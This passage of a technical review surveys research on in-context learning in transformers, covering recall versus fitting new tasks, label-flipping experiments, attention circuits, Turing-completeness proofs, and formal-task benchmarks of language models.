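| Change ΔW | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | ΔWa = (2, 6) |
| New matrix W + ΔW, without context | (2, 3) | (6, 4) | (W + ΔW)a = (5, 10) |

Both rows of ΔW are multiples of (1, 1), so ΔW has rank 1. It has no effect on vectors perpendicular to a, such as (1, −1). Many other updates to W would also give the right output, but this one has the smallest sum of squared entries. In a standard block, the attention output also passes directly into the residual stream, so an exact match requires changing both W and the constants that the perceptron adds to its output.

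The original analysis simplified how a block combines its inputs. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every position in the text, every block, and the layer normalisation that standard transformers use. The predicted outputs closely matched the actual outputs of a five-layer transformer trained on linear regression. Innocenti and Achour left tests on language models to future work.

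Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues ran such tests in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025), presented at a 2026 conference. They adapted the formula to current model designs and tried it on Gemma 3 and Falcon, two families of open language models. In one test, they prompted Gemma for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt, changed the weights to compensate, and recalculated the changes for every new token. With 32-bit numbers, the changed model chose the same tokens as the original model with the prompt. With less precise 16-bit numbers, the choices matched 87.5% of the time, and a more stable version of the formula raised this to 100%.

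### An identity that holds for recall too

The identity held for the Mars prompt even though that prompt contained no examples to learn from. Dherin and colleagues state that it holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained model. It also holds if another kind of layer that can use context replaces attention.

Suppose a prompt gives the first line of a famous poem and the model continues with the second. The first line changes the attention output, so some weight change ΔW would produce the same continuation without it. This does not mean that the model learned the poem from its first line. The same formula applies when a model copies a random token or fits a line to new data. Because the identity holds for both recall and learning, we can't use it alone to determine which occurred. Goldwaser and colleagues also caution that the equivalence does not imply that a transformer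 carries out this learning algorithm.

Dherin and colleagues also describe the changes as steps of gradient descent, with one step for each token added to the context. They acknowledge that this follows from the algebra, because for any sequence of changes to a matrix, one can define losses whose gradients produce it. The description is informative only if the losses relate to the task. With linear attention and suitable weights, the changes amount to one step of gradient descent on the squared error, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. In a transformer trained on regression, the changes reduced the error much as fine-tuning did and pointed in similar directions. These results are useful for regression, but the language model tests measured only whether the outputs matched.

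The required change also depends on the current token, whereas a learner that had fitted w could use the same w for every new case. Dherin and colleagues therefore looked for one fixed change that would replace the context for many inputs. In a one-layer regression model, they calculated such a change from 100 inputs. With this change and no context, the model was nearly as accurate on new inputs as the original model with its context. A similar result in a language model would not show whether the model had fitted the task to the examples or recalled it from training, because either would apply equally well to new cases.

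### Behavioural tests on pretrained models

Another approach is to look for signs of learning from error. After reading "The chef gave the waiter a plate", people are more likely to use the same sentence structure next, instead of "gave a plate to the waiter". Psychologists call this structural priming. The effect is stronger when the verb usually takes the other structure, a pattern called the inverse frequency effect. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) explains that a learner driven by error should show this pattern, because a surprising example produces a larger error and so a larger update.

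Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, found the inverse frequency effect in language models and concluded that their in-context learning can be viewed as error-driven. This is evidence against mechanisms in which every example has the same influence. Simple counting also gives surprising examples more influence, so the effect isn't evidence for gradient descent in particular. In the earlier Markov chain example, ten observations gave the most common state a probability of 54% and the rarest 15%. One more observation of the common state would raise its probability to 57%, while one more of the rare state would raise its probability to 21%.

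In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B with two standard classifiers on six text classification tasks. One classifier was logistic regression, which they used to represent gradient descent. The other was nearest neighbours, which predicts the most common label among the examples most similar to the new case. All five models received the same examples, which the researchers selected for their similarity to the new case.

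On average, the language models' answers agreed slightly more with nearest neighbours. This is only weak evidence for label copying over gradient descent, because a single gradient step is itself a similarity-weighted sum of labels. Narnoli and Surdeanu note that a nonlinear classifier trained by gradient descent might have matched the models better.

The comparison depended strongly on the task. With ten news examples, all five systems were 88% or 89% accurate. On film reviews, the classifiers reached 72% and 73%, while the language models reached 90% to 93%. The language models could presumably already judge a review's tone, which neither classifier could learn to do from ten examples. An account of few-shot learning that mentions only the examples in the prompt would leave out this existing ability.

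Some prompts contain scores instead of labels. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) gave pretrained models several earlier answers to the same question, each with a score. The prompts shifted the models' outputs in directions similar to those from fine-tuning with a policy gradient, a method that makes high-scoring answers more likely. They call the correspondence a structural analogy, which is exact only in a simplified model. Any method that favours the better answers would shift the outputs in roughly this way.

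Direct evidence of gradient steps inside a network therefore still comes from small models trained on tasks such as regression. For language models trained on text, the evidence consists of an exact mathematical identity that holds whatever the model is doing, and similarities in behaviour that other mechanisms could also produce. These models could still be using some form of online or layer-by-layer gradient descent. To show that one does, researchers would need to find the errors on the prompt's examples in the model's internal vectors, then change those errors and test whether the predictions change as the algorithm requires.

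## When a model recalls a stored task and when it fits a new one

A model that answers correctly after a few worked examples may have recognised a task from its training or fitted a new rule to the examples. Both can lead to the same answer, so researchers often can't tell from accuracy alone which one happened. But when they build the training data themselves, they know every task in it and can choose prompts for which recalling a task and fitting a new rule would give different numbers.

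### Inferring which task produced the prompt

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the idea of recall a mathematical form. They treat each training document as the product of a hidden concept, such as "biography", which determines what tends to follow what. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. On this account, it does the same with a prompt full of examples:

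P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) · P(concept | prompt),

where the sum runs over all the concepts in the training data.

Their example is a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", which GPT-3 completes with "Polish". Suppose there are only two possible concepts, that a nationality follows each name or that an occupation does, and both are equally likely at first. If each example is ten times as probable under the nationality concept, two examples make the odds 100 to 1 in favor of nationality. If the occupation concept had been 100 times as common in training, two examples would only make the odds even, and the model would need two more to reach 100 to 1. In both cases, the examples select a concept the model already has, without teaching it where Curie came from.

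Xie and colleagues proved that, given enough examples, this inference works even on a list of unrelated people, which looks nothing like a biography. The proof assumes that each example contains more evidence about the concept than the unnatural jumps between examples obscure, and that the prompt's concept is among those in the training data.

Xie and colleagues also trained small models on artificial text from five concepts. The models' accuracy rose with the number of examples, but a transformer given prompts from five new concepts failed to learn them. With so few training concepts, the result is weak evidence about models trained on the web. They suggested that a model might get around this limit by learning general operations, such as copying or reordering, and applying them to content it had never seen them used on. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) develops a similar idea.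 A model that only infers stored tasks can't select a task that had zero probability in training, but it may still carry out that task by chaining subtasks it knows.

### Two predictions for the same prompt

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested the recall account on linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Garg and colleagues had trained most of their transformers on a new random function for every prompt. Raventós and colleagues instead drew a fixed set of M functions and trained only on those, so a model could in principle store them all.

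The best method for predicting on the training functions is then a weighted average of the stored slopes:

w = [w₁ exp(−E₁/2σ²) + … + w_M exp(−E_M/2σ²)] / [exp(−E₁/2σ²) + … + exp(−E_M/2σ²)].

Here Eᵢ is the sum of the squared errors of slope wᵢ on the examples in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the label noise. A slope that fits the examples better gets more weight. For a new function drawn from the distribution that produced the training set, the best method is ridge regression. Its penalty equals σ² because the slopes have a variance of 1.

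Suppose the stored slopes are 1 and −1 and the noise variance is 0.25. The prompt contains the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), followed by the query 3. The true slope is 3, so the right answer is 9. Slope 1 misses the two labels by 2 and 4, for a total squared error of 20, and slope −1 misses them by 4 and 8, for a total of 80. The weights are therefore proportional to exp(−40) and exp(−160). Slope 1 gets almost all the weight, although it fits badly, and the prediction is 3. Ridge regression gives a slope of (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) / (1 + 4 + 0.25), or 2.86, so it predicts 8.6.

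| Prompt | True answer | Average of stored slopes | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3), (2, 6), then 3 | 9 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| (1, 1), (2, 2), then 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

More examples don't help recall when the prompt uses a new slope. Adding the pair (4, 12) to the first prompt would move the ridge prediction to 8.9 but leave the recall prediction at 3, because no average of the stored slopes, 1 and −1, can equal the prompt's slope of 3. Recall does better on the second prompt, which uses a stored slope. Training on a fixed set of functions therefore favors recall, since ridge regression would give a slightly higher training loss.

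### How many training tasks it takes

In the main experiment, each function had eight slopes, one for each number in the input, and each prompt held up to 16 examples. The eight-layer transformer trained on 128 million prompts, regardless of the number of training functions. Raventós and colleagues compared its predictions with those of both formulas, on the training functions and on new ones.

With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer performed like the recall formula, doing as well as possible on the training functions and badly on new ones. With more training functions, it began to beat the recall formula on new functions but lost some accuracy on the training set. By 32,768 training functions, it performed close to ridge regression, while the recall formula was still much worse on new functions.

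Further training gives a sharper test. Seeing more prompts per function should help a model memorise, and with 1,024 to 16,384 functions, more training did move its predictions away from ridge regression. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, the effect reversed, and more training brought the predictions closer to ridge regression. This threshold was lower for a smaller transformer, between 2,048 and 4,096 functions, and in the main setting it roughly doubled each time the number of slopes doubled.

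Raventós and colleagues tested whether a model with thousands of stored functions could handle new ones by remembering the stored ones only vaguely. They replaced each stored function in the recall formula with a cloud of nearby ones and chose the cloud size that worked best on new functions, but the transformer still did better than this formula. They also tested functions halfway between two training functions. With 32 training functions, the transformer did no better on these than the recall formula, but with 32,768 it matched ridge regression. Blending stored tasks therefore doesn't explain these results well, at least not in the way this formula does it. However, the new functions were new only in a fairly narrow sense, because they were still linear and came from the same distribution as the training functions.

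### Loss against complexity

If recall gives the lowest training loss, it's puzzling that a model would learn anything else. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a tradeoff between how well a strategy predicts the training data and how complex it is. They compare trained transformers with a memorizing predictor, which allows only for the tasks in the training set, and a generalizing predictor, which allows for every task that the underlying distribution could produce. They did this in three settings:

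| Setting | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the next ball drawn from an urn | Averages the urns used in training, weighted by how well each fits the draws so far | Counts each type of ball drawn so far and adds one |
| Linear regression | Averages the stored slopes | Uses ridge regression |
| Label a noisy item | Uses the stored labels of similar training items and ignores the rest of the prompt | Copies the labels of similar items in the prompt |

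In all three settings, the transformers' behaviour was close to one of the two predictors for most combinations of task diversity and training time. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore model a transformer's output as a weighted average of both predictions, with

log(weight of memorizing / weight of generalizing) = γN^(1−α) · ΔL − C.

N is the number of training steps so far, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is than the generalizing predictor's on the training tasks. C is how much more complex the memorizing predictor is. Each predictor's complexity is estimated as the compressed file size of the code and data it needs. C grows with task diversity because the memorizing predictor needs a list of all the training tasks, while the generalizing predictor stays the same size.

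Suppose C is 20, α is 0.5 and γΔL is 0.1. After 10,000 steps, the right-hand side is 10 − 20 = −10, and the generalizing predictor has more than 99.99% of the weight. After 40,000 steps, the right-hand side is 0 and the two predictors have equal weight. After 90,000 steps, it is +10 and the memorizing predictor has almost all the weight. If doubling the complexity raised C to 40, the weights would not be equal until 160,000 steps, four times as long. This is why a moderate increase in the number of tasks can delay memorization past the end of any practical training run.

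The formula has three adjustable constants, α, γ and one that scales complexity, which Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to part of the data for each set of 11 training runs. It then predicted the transformers' outputs very well, accounting for 97% of their variance on average in regression. It also captured how widening the multilayer perceptrons increased memorization, as though the penalty for complexity were smaller in a larger network. But the measure of complexity is crude. In three of the classification conditions, the formula worked only after the researchers multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five. They tested the formula only on prompts from training tasks.

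Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens above the threshold. In their regression runs with 256 or 512 tasks, the transformer kept getting closer to ridge regression, as Raventós and colleagues had found, but it approached the memorizing predictor even faster. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the transformer would probably end up memorizing. This is an extrapolation, since the runs ended while the models could still handle new tasks.

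### An ability that appears and then fades

With a moderate number of tasks, the same formula predicts that a model will first learn to handle new tasks and later lose the ability. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) had already observed this in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained 12-layer transformers to label the last character in a sequence of handwritten characters, where each earlier character was followed by its numerical label. Every kind of character kept the same label throughout training, and three labelled examples of the last character's kind always appeared earlier in the sequence. A model could therefore either memorise the labels or copy the right one from the sequence.

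To find out whether the model was recalling stored labels or learning new ones from the context, researchers tested it on sequences that randomly relabelled characters as 0 or 1, which made memorised labels useless. Accuracy on this test rose early in training and then gradually declined, even though the training loss was still falling. An earlier study with the same settings missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, while most of these runs lasted 50 million.

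Deeper models lost the ability about as quickly as shallower ones. Having more kinds of character, or making some much more common than others, delayed the loss. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it if the penalty wasn't too strong. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models, but they suggest that the great variety of words in text, many of them rare, may be why no one had reported such a decline in those models.

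In a follow-up study, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) looked inside a much smaller network, with two layers of attention and only two labelled characters per sequence. Suppose that character X always has label 24 in training and character Y always has label 25. A test sequence then pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, and ends with X. Copying from the sequence gives 25, while recall from training gives 24. The network mostly answered 25 early in training and 24 at the end.

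By the end of training, the network was using what it had memorised to choose between the labels in the sequence, whichever characters they were next to. It could not rely on recall alone, since it did barely better than chance when the right label did not appear anywhere in the sequence.

The two strategies share much of the same circuit. Early in training, the network copies labels with an ordinary induction circuit. Later, the previous-token heads in the first layer attend to their own position instead of the previous one, while the second layer hardly changes. When the researchers put the second layer's final weights into earlier checkpoints, the checkpoints that had originally copied from the sequence still did.

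Sharing parts also helps the network learn to copy. A new network trained only on sequences that required copying made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly if it started with the finished second layer of a normally trained network. But if the later strategy had already formed completely, copying never developed. "Coopetition" in the paper's title refers to this mix of cooperation and competition.

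The decline is also avoidable. In the normal data, the matching character in the sequence was usually in someone else's handwriting, which made copying less reliable. When Singh and colleagues used the identical image both times, copying persisted, including in a 12-layer model. This fits the explanation from loss and complexity, because a simple strategy should last if the complex one no longer predicts better.

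### Training data that favours learning from the prompt

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) introduced the character sequences in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* to study why training on text leads models to learn from context. Words in text are "bursty". A surname, for example, may be absent from thousands of news stories and then appear ten times in one. Memorising facts about such a name is slow because the name is rare overall, but looking back through the story helps right away.

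Chan and colleagues varied this property by changing how many training sequences contained repeated examples of the character to be labelled. More repetition led to better learning from context and worse memory for labels. Increasing the number of kinds of character from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800, had the same effects. Learning from context also improved when a character could have different labels in different sequences, much as a word can have several meanings. Making characters of the same kind look less alike made the task harder, but it also improved learning from context, because the variation hampered memorization more. Data diversity similarly influenced whether Li and Webb's networks used abstract roles.

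In these experiments, a model that was good at one strategy was poor at the other, except when some kinds of character were far more common than others. In the best case, the second most common kind appeared half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies in many languages follow roughly this pattern. With this distribution, the models memorised the labels of the most common characters and could still learn new labels from context.

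Chan and colleagues also found that recurrent networks, an older design without attention, did not learn from context even when trained on data that led transformers to do so. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, however, recurrent networks did better than transformers, probably because the tasks differed. Xie and colleagues' models only had to identify one of five familiar concepts, while Chan and colleagues tested whether a model could look up the new label of a character it had never seen.

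### Random, flipped and new labels

No one has a list of the tasks in a language model's training data, so researchers have to separate recognition from learning in another way. They usually change the labels in the examples. For a positive film review, the two abilities lead to these answers:

| Labels in the examples | If the model only recognises the task | If the model learns the labels |
|---|---|---|
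| Random | "positive" | No consistent answer |
| Flipped | "positive" | "negative" |
| New ("foo" for positive, "bar" for negative) | "positive" | "foo" |

Early results seemed to favour recognition. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Min and colleagues of 12 models, including GPT-3, in which random labels lowered accuracy only slightly. The models could evidently identify the task from the reviews and the format. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that the effect of changing labels depended on model size. Small models largely ignored flipped labels, while larger ones could follow them, and sufficiently large models could also learn labels unrelated to the task.

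Later tests on small models had mixed results. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models given examples with flipped labels followed them on about 52% of film reviews, which is close to guessing. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model tested, including some with about 1.3 billion weights, learned flipped labels on tasks that require understanding a passage. These results may be compatible, because the second study measured improvement as examples were added, and a model can rise from 10% to 50% on flipped labels while still doing no better than chance on a two-label task.

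Flipped labels also take longer to learn than other changes in behaviour. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a language model needed many more examples to learn flipped labels for financial news than to adopt a persona. Xie and colleagues' account can explain this, because a strong expectation from training takes more evidence to overcome.

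Commercial models can learn new labels too. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) tested four of them, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, on sorting images into four categories with arbitrary labels. With eight examples, they were right 50% to 89% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With the ordinary labels, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 88% to as low as 12% as examples were added. Even a capable model can therefore learn a task's labels from examples without reliably recognising the task. None of the four models is still at the frontier.

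Liu (2026) found in *In-Context Fixation* that the labels in a prompt can override a model's knowledge. The task was to say whether a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" referred to a dog or a cat. When all eight examples had the label "cat", six models with up to 8 billion weights were right about dogs at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples used both labels. In another test, where the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, the models gave those words a combined 42% to 67% of the probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%.

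Liu argues that this contradicts Xie and colleagues, because a Bayesian learner should treat varied nonsense as uninformative. But eight examples that all end in a nonsense word are good evidence that the ninth will too, so a Bayesian learner would probably also become less likely to predict "dog". A more informative result comes from reading off the predictions of intermediate layers in a Llama model with a billion weights. Even when every example had the label "cat", layers 9 to 11 favoured the correct animal almost every time, but later layers overrode it.

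### Attaching a new label to a familiar category

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three models with 3 to 4 billion weights learn new labels. A typical prompt has 12 lines such as "The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar", with pleasant sentences labelled "foo". At each label token, about 20 heads in the middle layers read the preceding sentence and record its class, so the vector at "bar" represents both the word and the fact that it followed a complaint. When the model reaches the new sentence, about 90 heads in later layers compare its class with these records and copy the labels that match.

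This is an induction circuit that matches classes instead of tokens. As in the simpler circuit, the heads use separate information for matching and copying. Gao and Gao showed this by activation patching between pairs of almost identical prompts. When they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout, 86% of the effect in one model passed through the values that later layers read at the label tokens. When they changed one sentence from pleasant to unpleasant and kept its label, most of the effect passed through the keys. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class made almost no difference, so only the class seems to matter.

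Recognition and learning both contribute to the answer here. The model could already tell pleasant sentences from unpleasant ones after its training, and the prompt supplied only the link to "foo" and "bar". Success with new labels is therefore evidence that a model can learn an arbitrary link from context, but not that it can learn a new category.

The same circuit works when the labels are ordinary words. It then accounts for the examples' influence on the answer, while the influence of the words' usual meanings comes from elsewhere in the model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) also found largely separate heads for the two abilities. The recognition heads, which were more similar across tasks, mostly attended to the labels in the examples, while the learning heads mostly attended to the new case. This division doesn't fully match Gao and Gao's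 circuit, in which the heads that find the right label attend to the examples, so which heads count as "learning" heads seems to depend on the test.

Gao and Gao found the same parts in models of four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The models that followed flipped labels more strongly also had heads that suppressed the words' usual meanings more. Small models may therefore have the circuit for learning new associations but fail on flipped labels because their stored associations override the new ones.

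## How general in-context computation is

Calling in-context learning "general-purpose" can mean at least three things. The operation may work on any content, as when an induction head copies a pair of tokens that never appeared together in training. The model may handle any task in a family, as Garg and colleagues' transformers did when they fitted new linear functions. Or the model may be able to carry out any algorithm. A model that can copy any token, or attach a new label to any familiar category, may still be unable to do much else.

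Theorists have proved versions of the last and strongest claim, but their proofs only show what a transformer could do with ideal weights. Experiments on how trained models handle unfamiliar tasks have had much more mixed results.

### Simulating a Turing machine with attention

A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that theorists use to define which functions are computable. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed table of rules. Given the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, the table determines what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. A class of systems is Turing-complete if, for every function a Turing machine can compute, some system in the class can compute it.

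Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, proved that transformers are Turing-complete. Their transformer generates one output per step of the machine, and each output records the machine's state and the symbol under its head. The transformer never stores the tape as a whole. It works out what it needs from its earlier outputs, in three layers:

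1. The first layer looks up the rule for the current state and symbol, which gives the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move.
2. The second layer uses attention to combine all the moves so far, which gives the head's new position.
3. The third layer attends to the last step at which the head was in that cell, and copies the symbol that the machine wrote there.

Suppose the machine has done the following:

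| Step | Cell | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | right |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | left |

The head has moved right twice and left once, so it is now in cell 1. It was last there at step 1, when it wrote 0, so the machine reads 0. This lookup resembles what an induction head does, except that the layer matches cell numbers instead of tokens.

The proof makes two strong assumptions. One is hard attention, in which a head attends only to the position with the highest score. The other is unlimited numerical precision, which the transformer needs to distinguish more and more positions as the computation goes on. Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the result fails if precision is fixed. Each Turing machine also needs its own transformer, with larger vectors for a machine that has more states or symbols.

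Later proofs rely on weaker assumptions. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, replaced hard attention with the softmax attention that real models use. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a construction in which the precision of the attention weights still grows without bound, but only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps, which is very slow.

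### Programs in the prompt

A language model has to do many tasks with one set of weights, so a separate transformer for each machine is a poor model of prompting. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, designed a transformer that runs a program given in its input, along with a memory and a scratchpad for intermediate results. After each pass through the layers, the entire output becomes the next input, so the same layers run repeatedly.

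The basic version runs a single instruction, which subtracts the number at address a from the number at address b, stores the result at b, and jumps to instruction c if the result is zero or less. If a holds 2 and b holds 5, repeating the instruction changes b to 3, then 1, then −1, at which point the program jumps. This one instruction was already known to be enough to build any computation. Nine layers are enough to run a program made of these instructions, whatever its length. With a more flexible instruction, 13 layers can invert a matrix or train a small neural network by gradient descent on data in the prompt.

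Giannou and colleagues set all the weights by hand, and they caution that their method has nothing in common with how developers train real language models. Their loop also feeds every vector in the sequence back to the first layer, whereas an ordinary language model feeds back only its latest token.

In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that, without a loop, a single fixed transformer can compute any computable function by generating tokens in the usual way, given a suitable prompt. The prompt contains a program in a small language with two tapes. Its instructions move a head, write 0 or 1, jump to another instruction depending on the current symbol, or halt. Programs can be any length but the vocabulary is fixed at 23 tokens, so a jump is written as a run of plus or minus signs, one for each instruction of distance.

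The transformer runs the program by writing a log of what it has done. At each step, attention recovers from the log which instruction comes next and what the tapes contain. When the program halts, the transformer writes out the answer. It stores a way of running programs, because its finite number of weights could not store each of the infinitely many functions separately. The construction assumes hard attention and exact arithmetic, although the number of bits it needs grows only logarithmically with the length of the input and the computation.

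These proofs support generality over algorithms in a limited sense. In Qiu and colleagues' construction, the prompt specifies the algorithm, so the transformer only has to follow it. If a prompt instead pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, the model must find the rule before applying it, and a model that can execute any program it is given could still be unable to do that.

### Why one pass is weaker than many steps

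All of these transformers have to run for many steps, because a model with 32 layers can carry out at most 32 sequential rounds of attention before it outputs a token. A longer prompt lets the model do more work in parallel in each round but doesn't add rounds.

Theorists therefore compare a single pass to a circuit of fixed depth. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys this approach. The relevant class of problems, TC⁰, contains those that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The circuit may get wider as inputs get longer, but not deeper.

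Tracking the order of five cups through a long series of swaps is probably outside TC⁰. A person can do this easily by updating the order after every swap, but no one knows how to do it for arbitrarily many swaps in a fixed number of parallel rounds. Most complexity theorists believe this is impossible, though no one has proved it.

Generated text gets around the limit, because each new token goes back through the first layer. A 32-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out up to 32,000 rounds in sequence, and it could solve the cup problem by writing down the order after every swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds:

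| Steps generated for an input of length n | Problems that transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most those solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | At least all those that a finite-state machine can solve |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly those solvable in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input once, and its only memory is which of a fixed set of states it is in. The cup problem is an example, with one state for each of the 120 possible orders. The two upper limits at the top of the table hold for fairly realistic transformers whose precision grows with log n. The abilities in the lower rows require idealised attention, slightly modified layer normalisation, and the right weights, which training may not find.

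In most of the experiments on induction heads, abstract roles and regression, the model had to answer immediately after the examples. The limit on what a model can compute in a single pass applies there, so no prompt could make the model carry out every algorithm. Models that write long intermediate text before answering don't face the same limit.

### Fixed windows and outside memory

Deployed models also have fixed precision and a fixed context window, which is the maximum amount of text they can process at once. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that most Turing-completeness proofs therefore describe a family of ever larger models instead of a single model. The constructions by Pérez and colleagues and by Qiu and colleagues need a window that holds the input and everything generated so far, and the looped transformer needs one that holds its program and all its memory.

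What a fixed model can compute depends heavily on how the system handles text that no longer fits in the context window. Many coding tools replace the older text with a summary. Cui and colleagues prove that such a system, reading its input in portions, can solve only problems that a finite-state machine can solve. For example, it cannot check whether two arbitrarily long strings are identical. A system can instead treat the text as a queue, where the model reads from the front, removes one token and adds a new one at the back. With the right weights, a model with a window of only two tokens can then carry out any computation whose memory needs grow in proportion to the input. If the model can freely read and write an external memory, the system as a whole can be Turing-complete.

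These limits concern inputs of unlimited length, and a laptop with a fixed amount of memory has them too. A window of 100,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 can hold about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ different texts, so being a finite-state machine hardly restricts what such a model could do in practice. The results are more useful for showing where computing power comes from, since two systems with the same model can differ greatly in what they can compute.

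Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a limit that applies even with unlimited precision, described in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. Softmax never gives a token zero attention, so each token's possible share shrinks as the text grows. They proved that changing one token in a text of length n changes a fixed transformer's output by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, where L is the number of layers. This bound approaches zero as n grows. But changing one digit in a long sum should change the answer, so the transformer can't keep giving the right answer a high probability at every length. Hard attention avoids this problem, which is one reason it matters whether a proof assumes it.

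They also tested three trained models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. In one condition, the model had to solve the expression in a single response, which could include written reasoning. In the other, the model chose and calculated one operation at a time, while a simple program stored the current expression. With 30 operations, the second method was more accurate by 23 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions it was sometimes no better or even worse, because each extra call to the model was another chance for error. External memory evidently helped these models carry out a procedure they already knew, but the test didn't require them to learn a new one.

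### Nine formal tasks

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested whether trained models could learn tasks from a prompt. The nine tasks used artificial data such as binary strings and mazes, so that the models could not rely much on their knowledge of language. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, all released in 2023 or 2024. Prompts contained up to 100 examples. Some had nothing else, while others added a description of the task, the rules that generated the data, or worked reasoning steps.

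Six of the tasks were ones that de Wynter classes as solvable by a finite-state machine. Two more need a pushdown automaton, which also has a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. The last task asked for a number instead of a yes or no. The table gives the average accuracy of the models with the best prompt for each task, the accuracy of the best single model, and the accuracy of the best of three simple classifiers where de Wynter trained them:

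| Task | Type | Average of models | Best model | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a string contain "abcabb"? | Finite-state | 94% | 96% | 87% |
| Does a path visit every point of a graph once? | Finite-state | 89% | 93% | – |
| Is a vending machine's final balance right? | Finite-state | 81% | 94% | 84% |
| Is the number of zeros even? | Finite-state | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Do these moves join two parts of a path? | Finite-state | 77% | 83% | – |
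| Do these moves solve a maze? | Finite-state | 63% | 70% | – |
| Is this the result of these stack operations? | Pushdown | 73% | 92% | 72% |
| Is one string the reverse of another? | Pushdown | 61% | 77% | 72% |
| What is the vending machine's final balance? | Arithmetic | 16% | 20% | – |

De Wynter deliberately mislabeled 5% of the data, so a model that had fully learned a yes-or-no task would score about 95%. By this standard, the models learned to find the string pattern and little else. Accuracy usually peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful people often associate with few-shot learning.

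The classifiers beat the models' average on three of the five tasks where de Wynter compared them, but the best model beat the classifier on every task except counting zeros. The comparison favours the classifiers because they trained on 2,000 examples, more than the models saw. It still shows that the data contained enough information for a learner with that many examples to count zeros almost perfectly.

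The models' scores on finding a pattern and checking a maze differed by 31 points, even though a finite-state machine can do both tasks. This counts against the idea that the models could learn any finite-state task from a prompt. It doesn't prove that they used unrelated methods, because a maze has many more positions to keep track of than a six-letter pattern and so may need a machine with far more states.

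### Changing the test distribution

To test whether the models had learned the rules, de Wynter kept the rules the same but changed, in four increasing steps, the probabilities used to generate the test questions. With examples alone, accuracy fell by about 0.4 percentage points per step on average, or 2 points in total. With written reasoning, it fell by 1.4 points per step, or about 6 in total, and by about 11 for GPT-4o. These drops are fairly modest, but the averages include many prompts on which accuracy was already low and could not fall much further.

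Written reasoning had a mixed effect. It gave the best average on both pushdown tasks and both vending machine tasks, which require keeping track of something that changes. The theory of generated steps would predict this. But written reasoning made the models more sensitive to how closely the test questions resembled the examples, so the steps they wrote may have followed patterns in the examples as well as the rule.

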